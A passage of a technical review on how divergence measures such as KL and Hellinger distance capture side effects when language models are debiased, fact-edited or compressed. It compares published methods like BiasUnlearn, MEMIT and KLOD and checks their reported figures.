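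| doctor | 0.350 | 0.438 | 0.506 | 0.584 |
| surgeon | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.334 |
| nurse | 0.350 | 0.266 | 0.186 | 0.079 |
| midwife | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Average bias | 0.275 | 0.179 | 0.113 | 0.043 |
| KL(modified‖original) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.143 | 0.342 |

The ratio of "doctor" to "surgeon" stays at 1.75 in every column because the two words have the same bias score. Each further reduction in bias adds more KL divergence than the last. Cutting bias by about a third requires a divergence of 0.045 nats, while cutting it by 85 percent requires more than seven times as much.

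The exponential form prevents this method from erasing a rare word such as "midwife", even though doing so would barely increase KL(modified‖original). No probability can fall by more than a factor of exp(β), so KL(original‖modified) can't exceed β.

When q brings the average bias to exactly τ, the last term in the identity is zero, and the divergence from the original splits into a necessary part and an unnecessary part. Suppose another method also reaches an average bias of 0.113 but leaves "midwife" at 0.10 and cuts "nurse" to 0.025. If "doctor" and "surgeon" share the rest in their original ratio, the method's divergence from the original is 0.34 nats. Only 0.14 of that was needed to reach the average, and the other 0.20 is the method's divergence from q*. Khalifa and colleagues give the identity in this form for any set of requirements on averages.

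The same solution appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. It rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ideal result multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/penalty weight). If the reward is minus the bias score and the penalty weight is 1/β, the result is q*.

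Calculating q* is easy for four words but not for whole texts. Only a finished text can be given a bias score, so a program can't apply the factor token by token as it writes. Shen and colleagues add that the model may not be able to represent q* when training changes only a small set of extra weights. Instead, they briefly train Qwen3-4B on a few safe texts when a passage of a story scores above a bias threshold. They also limit KL(new‖current) for each update, where "current" means the model just before that update.

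This limit doesn't directly control the distance from the original, because the total KL divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences from each step. Resetting the extra weights for every new prompt and updating only when the threshold is crossed both help. The method matched the bias scores of the best self-correction methods, with 12 percent better fluency. In a setting that favoured fluency, its reduction in bias compared with the unmodified model fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

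Another advantage of the target q* over most training losses is that it has a definite stopping point. Once the average bias reaches the limit, any further change only increases the divergence.

### BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn

BiasEdit, the weight-editing method described earlier (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), minimises the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the model's predictions for a stereotypical sentence and its anti-stereotypical counterpart. This gives it a different kind of stopping point, because the sum is smallest when the model treats the two sentences alike and would rise again if the model began to favour the anti-stereotypical one.

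The retention term is KL(original‖modified), computed on sentences completed with a meaningless word, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". Without this term, gender debiasing lowered the language modelling score of GPT-2 medium by 52 points, compared with 9 points with it. For Gemma-2b, a small Google model, the falls were 29 and 5 points.

These sentences are still group contexts, despite the odd word. If the program computes the divergence at every position, it also compares the models' predictions after "Girls tend to be more", where "soft" and "determined" are alternative next words. The retention term then works against the change that the debiasing loss is meant to produce.

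Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, introduced a method called BiasUnlearn and compared it with BiasEdit. Its loss has three terms:

- A forgetting term lowers the probability of stereotypical text relative to the original model.
- A second term trains the model on anti-stereotypical text in the ordinary way.
- A KL term keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original's.

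Liu and colleagues also guard against reversal, where the model starts to prefer anti-stereotypes. They mix a little anti-stereotypical text into the forgetting set. If the stereotype score for one type of bias falls below 50 on a development set, they swap the two sets for that type and continue training.

Here are their StereoSet results for all bias types combined. The last two columns give the change in language modelling score, as printed in the paper.

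| Model | Original stereotype score | BiasEdit | BiasUnlearn | Language change, BiasEdit | Language change, BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 | −2.63 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3 | 54.2 | 50.6 | −3.13 | −0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | −13.56 | −1.42 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.7 | 45.2 | 51.7 | −26.07 | −0.40 |

The contrast for Llama3-8B, 0.40 points against 26.07, is probably wrong, because the language modelling changes for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B seem to have been switched. The same table gives StereoSet's combined score, which depends only on the stereotype score and the language modelling score. For BiasEdit on Llama3-8B, a fall of 26.07 points would give a combined score of 61.5, while a fall of 13.56 points, the change listed for Mistral-7B, gives the 72.79 in the table. Switching the two models' changes reproduces eight of their ten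 combined scores to within 0.01, and the other two then differ from the printed values by a single digit.

So the likely falls for Llama3-8B are 13.56 points with BiasEdit and 1.42 with BiasUnlearn, which still does much less damage. The BiasEdit figure fits better with the results of Xu and colleagues, who report falls of 10 to 13 points for the same model.

With the switch, the results disagree on Mistral-7B instead, where BiasEdit would lose 26 points in Liu and colleagues' test but lost less than 9 in Xu and colleagues' own. The earlier *Acmite* result, a 24-point fall on Qwen3-4B, shows that large losses do occur. BiasEdit's side effects seem to depend heavily on the model and the settings.

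BiasUnlearn did little harm on other tests. Another model graded the conversational answers of the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, and the average grade fell from 7.83 before debiasing to 7.68 after. Scores on most language-understanding tasks changed by 0.03 or less.

Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of their KL term. Their formula is KL(modified‖original), but they describe the term as forcing the modified model to cover everything the original would produce, which is a property of KL(original‖modified). Under the formula as written, the modified model could drop uncommon words from unrelated text with little penalty.

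They also removed each part of the method in turn and trained GPT-2 large for 1,000 steps:

| Version | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.7 | 93.0 |
| Without the anti-stereotype term | 47.6 | 57.7 |
| Without the KL term | 43.1 | 88.2 |
| Without the mixed-in anti-stereotypes | 44.7 | 86.8 |

Most of the protection for language modelling came from training on anti-stereotypical text. The KL term added about 5 points and reduced overshoot. A term that covers only unrelated text can affect group contexts because the model uses the same weights for both.

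### Overshoot in the WarBias study

A larger study shows how weak that indirect effect can be. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) presents a collection, in Ukrainian and English, of stereotypes about military veterans and internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. Each of its 1,007 items contains a stereotype, a counter-stereotype and an unrelated sentence about the same group. One item contrasts "Veterans are unreliable employees" with "Veterans can be reliable and responsible employees", and its unrelated sentence describes veterans watching the rain from a cafe window.

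To measure bias, they compare the probability of each sentence with that of the same sentence with "people" in place of the group's name. This removes most of the effect of sentence length and wording. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which naming the group favours the stereotype over the counter-stereotype, so 50 is again ideal.

They debiased six models with BiasUnlearn and with weighted gradient ascent, which also trains the model to make stereotypical text less likely. Both methods included KL(original‖modified) on the unrelated sentences, with a weight of 1. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each combination of model, method, group and language, 48 in all. The test stereotypes came from different claims than the training stereotypes.

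The stereotype score fell in 46 of the 48 adapters, and the fall was statistically significant in 35. But a lower score is an improvement only if it is closer to 50 percent. Makovska and colleagues report that most Ukrainian adapters overshot, with scores of 20 to 35 percent, and they treat this as an open problem. In their full results, 35 of the 48 adapters ended up farther from 50 percent than the original model, 20 of them from BiasUnlearn and 15 from weighted gradient ascent.

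These Ukrainian results show the range:

| Model and group | Original | BiasUnlearn | Weighted gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, veterans | 77.5 | 26.6 | 58.1 |
| MamayLM-12B, displaced people | 66.1 | 23.5 | 57.9 |
| MamayLM-27B, displaced people | 54.3 | 16.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, displaced people | 68.9 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

BiasUnlearn lowered Gemma's score by 51 points, which took it past 50 and left it only 4 points closer to 50 than before. MamayLM-27B, a model adapted for Ukrainian, was nearly balanced at the start, but both methods gave it a clear preference for counter-stereotypes. The same settings hardly affected Qwen3-8B, so no single amount of training would have suited every model.

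The models' answers to questions changed much less than their sentence preferences. When the text contained the answer, accuracy stayed at its original level of 96.7 to 100 percent in 47 of the 48 adapters and fell by one point in the other. When the text didn't contain the answer, the correct response was "not enough information", and accuracy changed by at most 6 points in 46 adapters. In the other two, both for Llama-3.1-8B on veterans in Ukrainian, accuracy rose from 33 percent to 48 percent with BiasUnlearn and to 61 percent with weighted gradient ascent.

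Makovska and colleagues also removed the "not enough information" option, which forced the models to guess. The share of stereotypical guesses changed by less than 6 points for every adapter, even where the stereotype score had moved by 40 or 50. Either the large shifts in sentence probability have little effect on how these models answer questions, or the questions are too different from the training sentences to reveal the effect.

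These side-effect tests and the retention sentences all concern veterans and displaced people, so the study doesn't show whether predictions about unrelated topics, such as tax law or tea, stayed the same.

### Why a penalty on unrelated text can't stop overshoot

In methods of this kind, the total loss has the form

debiasing loss in group contexts + λ·(average KL in unrelated contexts).

The second part is zero whenever the two models agree on unrelated text, no matter what the modified model does in group contexts. A model flexible enough to treat the two kinds of context separately can therefore lower the first part as far as possible while keeping the second at zero. Raising λ doesn't prevent this, because λ only multiplies the second part.

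Whether the model overshoots then depends on where the debiasing loss is smallest. In BiasUnlearn, let r be the modified model's probability for a stereotypical text divided by the original's. The forgetting term simplifies to

(2/k)·ln(1 + r^k),

where k is a positive setting. This keeps falling as r approaches zero, and the term for anti-stereotypical text keeps falling as that text becomes more likely. Neither has a minimum at balance.

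Suppose the original model gives 0.6 to a stereotypical word and 0.4 to its opposite. With k = 1 and equal weights, the two terms add up to 2.30 at the start and 1.91 when the words are equally likely. The sum falls to 0.41 when the stereotypical word has probability 0.1 and its opposite has 0.9, so minimizing it pushes the model past balance.

Real models share weights between contexts, so a penalty on unrelated text usually slows the change, as it did for GPT-2 large. Swapping the training sets is a more direct remedy because it responds to the stereotype score itself. A loss that is smallest at equality, like BiasEdit's, also removes the incentive to overshoot, but BiasEdit still ended up with stereotype scores of about 45 on the two larger models in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

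Extending the KL penalty to group contexts would also limit overshoot, but it would pull the model back towards its original stereotypes, as Wang and colleagues found. A penalty for departing from the original applies to corrections as well as overcorrections, so another part of the method has to define balance.

### Comparing divergences during training

Go and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of f-divergences in debiasing. They defined a target distribution in the exponential form above and trained GPT-2 to match it, using in turn each direction of KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. All four measure the distance from the trained model to the target, so a low value doesn't mean the model stayed close to the original. The researchers tracked KL(modified‖original) separately.

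One task used GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. In the target distribution, half of the biographies have more female than male pronouns, and all contain a scientific word. KL(model‖target) gave the best results, though apparently with some loss of variety, and KL(target‖model) gave the worst.

The other task concerned regard, the classifier score for how favourably a text portrays people. Sentences about Muslims averaged 0.385, and the target was 0.568, the average for Christians. Training raised the ratio of the two from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, closing a little over a third of the gap, though total variation did poorly.

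The differences come partly from how training uses each divergence. The program samples texts from the current model, then adjusts each text's probability by a weight that depends on s, the target's probability for the text divided by the model's. Go and colleagues' general formula also gives the weight for H², which they didn't test.

| Divergence | Weight | At s = 100 | At s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
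| KL(target‖model) | s | 100 | 0.01 |
| KL(model‖target) | ln s − 1 | 3.6 | −5.6 |
| Total variation | ½ if s > 1, −½ if s < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln(1 + s) − ln 2 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| H² | ½·√s | 5 | 0.05 |

With KL(target‖model), a single text to which the model gives far too little probability can dominate an update, which makes training noisy. With total variation, a text's weight jumps between ½ and −½ as s crosses 1, even when the model is very close to the target. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the weight changes smoothly, and texts to which the model gives too much probability are penalised only moderately. Go and colleagues found it reliable across their tasks, which also included sentiment, required words and summaries.

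H² would probably be less noisy than KL(target‖model) because the square of its weight, s/4, averages at most ¼ over texts sampled from the model, while the average square for KL(target‖model) has no upper limit. It is unknown whether training with H² would produce a better debiased model. A literature search found no debiasing method that trains with Hellinger distance. *FairPy* uses it only to measure the group gap.

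In several tasks, a model trained on another divergence had a lower KL(target‖model) than the model trained to minimise it. A divergence that works well as a test may therefore work badly as a training loss, and vice versa.

### Testing with the measure used in training

When training penalises divergence from the original model on certain sentences, a low value on those sentences mainly shows that the training worked. A model can stay close to the original on a few hundred sentences and drift elsewhere, so a useful test measures divergence on contexts not used in training.

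The test sentences should also differ enough from the training sentences. Many of the unrelated sentences in *WarBias* describe people listening to weather forecasts, drinking tea or waiting for a film to start. A sentence about veterans and the weather would be new but still very similar to these. Passages about law, cooking or computer code that mention neither group would be a better test of collateral change.

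A different measure can help as well, but only if the training penalty doesn't already control it. H² is at most half of either KL divergence, so after training with a KL penalty, a low H² on the same sentences adds almost no information. The other direction of KL is more informative. If training penalised KL(modified‖original), as in BiasUnlearn's printed formula, we could use KL(original‖modified) to check whether the model had nearly stopped using some uncommon words.

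## What full distributions reveal in edited and compressed models

Few debiasing studies report a before-and-after divergence on text where the model's predictions should stay the same. There is more evidence from factual editing, which rewrites a single fact in a model's weights, and from compression, which saves memory while trying to leave the output unchanged. Researchers in both fields have compared next-token distributions before and after the change, sometimes alongside older, simpler scores.

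### How far factual editing resembles debiasing

An edit that makes a model place the Louvre in Rome should leave everything else it has learned about museums, France and Italy unchanged. Researchers usually insert false facts like this one because a model that gives the false answer after the edit probably got it from the edit and not from its training. Debiasing also aims for a limited change, and BiasEdit applies model editing to stereotypes.

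Debiasing is only partly like factual editing. Few sentences mention the Louvre, so nearly any other text can serve as unrelated text, whereas a gender stereotype can affect any sentence that contains "she", a woman's name or a job title. A factual edit also has one new correct answer, while debiasing usually has to adjust several probabilities, and people may disagree about the right values.

Even for facts, it is hard to separate what should change from what should stay. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, study edits that should change some related facts but not others. If an edit moves an athlete to a new team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. They tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On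 average, 63 percent of the dependent facts changed as they should. But 65 percent of the facts meant to stay the same were right before the edit and wrong after it.

Debiasing has the same difficulty. If a method weakens the link from "woman" to "nurse", the pronoun after "The nurse said that" should probably become less predictable too. The prediction after "The nurse gave the patient an" should stay the same. Both sentences are close to the stereotype, but a low divergence is desirable only for the second.

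### Two tokens or the whole vocabulary

In 2023, model-editing researchers commonly tested for side effects with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. One edit changes the model's answer for the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test then gives the model prompts about other French speakers, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The score is the share of these prompts on which "French" still has a higher probability than "English".

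Like a StereoSet item, this test checks only the order of a few options, so it can miss other effects of an edit. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2 medium to put the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" does not detect.

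"Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models" adds KL(original‖modified) over the whole vocabulary to the CounterFact test. It also introduces CounterFact+, which places the edited statement before each prompt. One resulting prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English ...".

These are the results for GPT-J, with KL divergence in millionths, as printed:

| Model | Score, prompt alone | Score, edit sentence first | KL, prompt alone | KL, edit sentence first |
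|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

ROME changes the weights of one layer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several. MEMIT looks almost harmless on the ordinary prompts, but when the edit sentence is placed before them, its score falls by more than half and its KL divergence rises about elevenfold.

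Only part of that fall is damage from editing, because the unedited model's score also drops, from 0.83 to 0.63. This is probably because the extra sentence contains the wrong answer and language models tend to repeat recent words. The difference between 0.63 and 0.40 is a better estimate of MEMIT's effect. KL divergence doesn't need this correction, because it compares both models on the same prompt and an unedited model always scores zero.

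The choice of prompts changed which method looked best. MEMIT does best on both the two-token score and KL divergence with ordinary prompts, but constrained fine-tuning does best on both when the prompts begin with the edit sentence. A team that switched to KL divergence but kept the ordinary prompts would still have wrongly concluded that MEMIT was best.

The choice of measure still affects how the editing methods compare. On GPT-2 XL with ordinary prompts, ROME and MEMIT have similar two-token scores, 0.76 and 0.77, but ROME's KL divergence is five times as high as MEMIT's. When the edit sentence comes before the prompt, constrained fine-tuning has a better two-token score (0.38) than MEMIT (0.32), but MEMIT has a slightly lower KL divergence.

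A debiasing test could use the same idea by putting a sentence about the group before an unrelated passage. A modified model's predictions might match the original's when a paragraph about tax law is tested alone, but differ when the same paragraph follows "My sister is a surgeon."

The printed KL values are too small to be the sum in the formula. In the unedited GPT-J, the probability of the correct answer exceeds that of the false one by 0.11 on average when the edit sentence comes first. After editing with ROME, the average difference is −0.12. The two probabilities therefore changed by a combined average of at least 0.23, so the average total variation is at least 0.115. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL divergence is at least 0.026 nats, more than a thousand times the printed 0.000018.

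One possible explanation is that the program divided the sum by the number of tokens in the vocabulary, as some common software does by default. Multiplying by about 50,000 to undo this gives plausible values of 0.9 nats for ROME and 0.5 for MEMIT, but the paper doesn't mention such a step. Dividing every result by the same number would leave the ratios between methods correct, but the figures can't be compared with KL values from other work.

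### When answer scores barely move

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested how well different scores respond when an edit becomes less careful. They used MEMIT, which chooses a weight change Δ by minimising

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖² + λ·Σ ‖Δk′‖².

W is the layer's current weight matrix. The first sum, over the facts to insert, pushes the layer's output for each input k towards a desired output m. The second sum, over inputs k′ from reference text such as Wikipedia, penalises any change in the layer's output for those inputs. A smaller λ weakens this penalty.

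They inserted 2,000 false facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct at once, repeated this with five values of λ, and tested each edited model on prompts the edits should not affect. Top-1 agreement is the percentage of prompts on which the original and modified models have the same most likely next token. Top-10 overlap is the average percentage of the original model's ten most likely next tokens that are also among the modified model's ten most likely.

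| λ | KL(original‖modified) | Top-1 agreement | Top-10 overlap | Correct answer beats false one | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 21.3 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 22.2 |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 89.2 | 23.8 |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 87.7 | 23.4 |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 87.2 | 23.1 |
| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 87.1 | 23.0 |

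As the constraint weakened, KL divergence rose 37-fold and top-1 agreement fell by 21 points. But the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer ranked above the false one fell by less than 3 points, and exact answers became slightly more common.

The contrast was sharper on ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. Top-1 agreement fell from 82.6 to 29.4 percent as the constraint weakened, while the share of correct answer tokens rose from 39.4 to 42.9 percent. The unedited model scored 38.5 percent.

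Editing is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. Training on thousands of short answers may instead have taught it to write in the dataset's style. Liu and colleagues checked 2,000 of the ZsRE questions and found that the unedited model's answer agreed with the dataset's only 33 percent of the time. Even when the two agreed, the model hardly ever used the dataset's exact wording. For example, it might write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

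Another weakness of the test for correct tokens is that it supplies the earlier words of the correct answer before the model predicts the next one. A model given "Massachusetts" can predict "Institute" without any information about the question. The unedited model still got 37.6 percent of the tokens right on the questions where its own answer disagreed with the dataset's.

Answer scores sometimes fall. The same change in λ lowered the score comparing correct and false answers by 9 points on GPT2-XL and by 17 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. KL divergence did not always rise as the constraint weakened. On ZsRE with the Qwen model, the last weakening of the constraint lowered KL divergence from 5.02 to 4.76, even though top-1 agreement fell further.

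A more basic objection is that the experiment compares KL divergence with a constraint it would be expected to track. The constraint limits how much one part of the model changes on reference text, and KL divergence measures how much the final output changes. The experiment shows that KL divergence is sensitive to change, but not that the change is harmful. A flat answer score could be correct if the model had only changed its wording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the constraint doesn't fully determine how well an edit preserves other knowledge. Their KL divergence also covers only the first token after each question, so it can miss damage later in an answer.

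They also offer evidence that doesn't depend on λ. If a score reflects something real about an editing method, it should rank methods similarly on different datasets. They ranked ten methods on the false facts and on ZsRE, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Score | τ as printed | τ for the ten methods alone |
|---|---|---|
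| KL(original‖modified) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Top-1 agreement | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Exact answer | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Looser answer score | −0.09 | 0.07 |

The printed values match the published scores only if the unedited model counts as an eleventh method. The unedited model automatically ranks first under KL divergence and top-1 agreement, so the last column leaves it out, and the gap remains wide. The comparison is slightly unfair to the looser answer score because the researchers had to use a different version of it on each dataset. A method that makes large changes on one dataset will probably make large changes on another, so a consistent ranking might not reflect harm.

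KL divergence ranks the methods less consistently than top-1 agreement does because of one method, WISE, which stores new facts in additional memory. On the false facts, WISE has the lowest KL divergence, 0.09, but only 18 percent of its edits worked. On ZsRE, it ranks seventh of the ten methods by KL divergence, at 1.75, but first by top-1 agreement, at 53 percent. WISE may leave about half of the ZsRE predictions nearly unchanged and change many of the others drastically, although averages alone can't confirm this.

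Top-k overlap is easier to interpret than KL divergence, but it ignores probabilities. In the earlier hospital example, edit A made "nurse" twice as common, and edit B almost eliminated "midwife". Neither changed the order of the four words, so both would score 100 percent for every value of k.

### Leaving out the words that should change

In a group context, a divergence over the whole vocabulary mixes the intended change with collateral change. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) separate the two for factual edits. At each position where the new answer should appear, they remove the answer token from both distributions and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The non-target KL is KL(original‖modified) between these rescaled distributions.

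Their editing method, KLOD, uses the non-target KL as a retention term. It raises the new answer's probability to a threshold, normally 0.85, and then stops pushing. They also used the measure to compare methods after inserting 3,000 false facts into Llama3-8B-Instruct. These figures are for the prompts used in editing:

| Method | Accuracy on the new answers | Full KL | Non-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|
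| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 4.96 | 4.65 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 8.42 | 5.60 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 15.94 | 8.97 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 4.94 | 0.15 |

Full KL can't distinguish a successful, narrow edit from a failed one that also disturbs other words. UltraEdit and KLOD have almost the same full KL, but UltraEdit usually failed to insert the new answer and changed the relative probabilities of the other words. KLOD almost always inserted the answer and left those relative probabilities nearly intact.

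KLOD scores low on these prompts partly because its training penalised this quantity. Still, on reworded prompts, which weren't used in training, its non-target KL was only 0.58, compared with 3.46 for the next best method. On unrelated prompts, KLOD kept the original model's most likely token 45 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for LocFT-BF. But its edits carried over less well to reworded prompts, with 47 percent accuracy compared with 56 percent for LocFT-BF.

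Jeong and colleagues also tried replacing the non-target KL penalty with a full one, after removing another retention term from both versions. Agreement on unrelated prompts fell from 41 to 33 percent. They attribute the drop to one part of the loss raising the answer's probability while another penalises that rise.

Debiasing usually involves several target words, so KL divergence splits into three parts, as it did for group words in the previous section. The part that measures change among the non-target words is the most likely to reflect collateral change. Its weight in the full KL is 1 − s, where s is the original model's total probability for the target words.

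For example, suppose a model completes "The woman performing surgery on a patient is a", and the aim is to reduce "nurse".

| Next token | Original | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| doctor | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| surgeon | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| volunteer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Full KL(original‖modified) | | 0.311 | 0.416 |
| Non-target KL | | 0 | 0.174 |

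Both methods reduce the probability of "nurse" by the same amount. Method 1 shares the freed probability among the other words in proportion to their original probabilities, so its non-target KL is zero. Method 2 gives all of it to "volunteer", so its non-target KL is 0.174. Multiplying that by 1 − s, which is 0.6, gives 0.105, the difference between the two full divergences.

Method 1 also makes the smallest change that achieves this reduction, according to the earlier calculation of the closest distribution under a bias limit. If every word outside the target list has a bias score of zero, the ideal result has a non-target KL of zero.

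The weakness of non-target KL is that it depends on which words are listed as targets. Suppose the designers want all the freed probability to go to "doctor", raising it to 0.60. With only "nurse" on the list, the non-target KL is 0.059, which penalises a change they wanted. Adding "doctor" to the list reduces it to zero. But a method that cut "nurse" and "doctor" to 0.02 each and kept "surgeon" twice as likely as "volunteer" would also score zero, even though "doctor" would be far below the intended 0.60.

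The target words need their own check, such as the gap between groups and a minimum probability for words that should remain likely. The list of target words is usually easy to write for editing, because the new answer is known in advance, but for a stereotype someone has to decide whether "midwife", "carer" and "assistant" belong on it, preferably before seeing the results.

When the target words have most of the probability, rescaling the other words' probabilities can exaggerate tiny changes among them, as it can with a short list of visible tokens. Multiplying the non-target KL by 1 − s corrects for this.

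The same approach works with squared Hellinger distance. Removing the target words and rescaling gives an H² of 0 for Method 1 and 0.047 for Method 2. This version would stay between 0 and 1 even if a method reduced the probability of one of the other words to zero. Jeong and colleagues don't test it, and they don't apply their own measure to debiasing.

### The same words in other contexts

A debiasing method can make "nurse" less likely after "woman" by making it less likely everywhere. A test on random text would probably miss this, because the word is unlikely in most sentences anyway.

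Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of damage in another setting. They edited models to stop them repeating passages from memory, then tested for side effects at three levels:

- Same-word contexts are other sentences where one of the edited words is the correct next token. The score is the percentage of originally correct predictions that become wrong.
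- Random contexts show how far the full distribution moves, measured by KL(original‖modified).
- General tests cover the likelihood of Wikipedia text and accuracy on three question-answering and reasoning tasks.

Their method, OVE-MA, changes at most 5 or 20 of the vectors that individual neurons add to the model's internal state. REVS, an earlier method, makes hundreds of such changes. The researchers restored the original weights after each passage, so the figures below are averages over separate edits.

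| Model and method | Same-word predictions lost | KL on random contexts | Largest fall in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, OVE-MA with 5 changes | 19.3% | 0.0004 | 0.3 points |
| OLMo-7B, OVE-MA with 20 changes | 53.3% | 0.0023 | 0.6 points |
| OLMo-7B, REVS | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.2 points |
| Llama2-7B, OVE-MA with 20 changes | 16.0% | 0.015 | 0.2 points |
| Llama2-7B, REVS | 12.4% | 1.06 | 8.8 points |

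Twenty changes to OLMo-7B made more than half of the same-word predictions wrong, although the KL divergence on random text was only 0.0023 nats. In llama.cpp's test, compressing Llama 3 8B to under a third of its size produced more than ten times that divergence, though the two tests used different texts and programs. The researchers favoured contexts where the original model gave the correct word a high probability, so the damaged predictions were not borderline cases.

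The two tests can also rank methods in opposite orders. On Llama2-7B, REVS lost fewer same-word predictions than OVE-MA with 20 changes, but its KL divergence on random text was about 70 times as high. The general test results were consistent with the KL divergence, since REVS lowered accuracy on one task by nearly 9 points.

Even variants of one method can rank differently on same-word predictions and KL divergence. With up to 5 changes on OLMo-7B, directly suppressing the memorised words reduced same-word predictions by 19 percent, with a KL divergence of 0.0004. Redirecting the model to its next most likely word reduced them by only 9 percent, but the KL divergence was 0.0063, about 15 times as high.

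For debiasing, same-word contexts would be sentences where a stereotyped word is correct for reasons unrelated to the group. "The clinic needs a doctor and a registered" is a better prompt than "After three years of training, she qualified as a registered", because "she" introduces gender. If "nurse" becomes much less likely in the better prompt, the method has weakened the word itself and not just its link with women. This test would also help with A-INLP, which could treat words such as "tackle" as gendered in a sentence about fishing.

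Small side effects from separate edits can add up to a large one. Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B in a row without restoring the weights. With up to 5 changes per edit, perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.6 and had risen by an average of only 1.3 after 50 edits. After 100 edits, it had risen by 1.5 with one ordering of the edits and by 108 with another. A debiasing method that corrects one stereotype at a time therefore needs a test of the final model as well as of each step.

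### Changed answers and compressed models

Accuracy can also hide changes, because gains cancel losses. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after it is modified may have given the same answers both times, or it may have lost 20 correct answers and gained 20 others. The number of changed answers, often called flips, is 0 in the first case and 40 in the second.

Counting flips only requires saving both models' answers. Top-1 agreement, which llama.cpp also reports for compressed models, is the equivalent measure for single tokens.

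However, a small change in probabilities can cause a flip. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a modification swaps those probabilities, the most likely answer changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. A much larger change can leave the most likely answer the same, as in the earlier example from *ProvenAI*. Flips therefore matter most when a program always takes the most likely answer, while KL divergence and H² are more informative when it samples.

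In *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed both KL divergence and Hellinger distance using Evo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts the next base in a DNA sequence. Their method compresses the model's memory of the sequence so far without changing the original weights. It inserts a summary token after every 100 bases and later keeps only the stored data for those tokens.

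One study compared the compressed and original versions of a DNA model using KL(original‖compressed), Hellinger distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence and two simpler distances. On human DNA, the median sum of absolute differences in probability across the four possible bases was 0.0016, which is a total variation of 0.0008. On virus DNA, which was outside the original model's training data, the median Hellinger distance was 0.0010 and the median KL divergence was below 0.00001 nats.

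The typical change was tiny by all five measures. This agreement is expected because, for small changes, KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance (H²). A Hellinger distance of 0.0010 gives an H² of 0.000001, so KL divergence should be about 0.000004 nats. Near-zero probabilities can make the two measures differ more, but they are less likely with only four main outcomes than with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

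The results don't show whether KL divergence and Hellinger distance would ever rank models differently, because only one compressed model has scores for both. The editing experiments compare many methods but report KL divergence and not Hellinger distance. Edits A and B are an invented example of a disagreement, and the results for these models don't include a real one.

WISE has a high average KL divergence on ZsRE but the best top-1 agreement, which suggests very large changes on some prompts and little change on others. H² limits how much each prompt can add to the average, so it might rank WISE closer to the top than KL divergence does. Liu and colleagues already had both models' distributions, which are enough to calculate H².

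## Whether divergence predicts lost abilities

A divergence measures how far a model's predictions have moved, but it doesn't show whether they have become worse. It can indicate damage only if models that move further also tend to lose more of their abilities. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from models trained on new tasks, such as mathematics or tool use. Such training often weakens older abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

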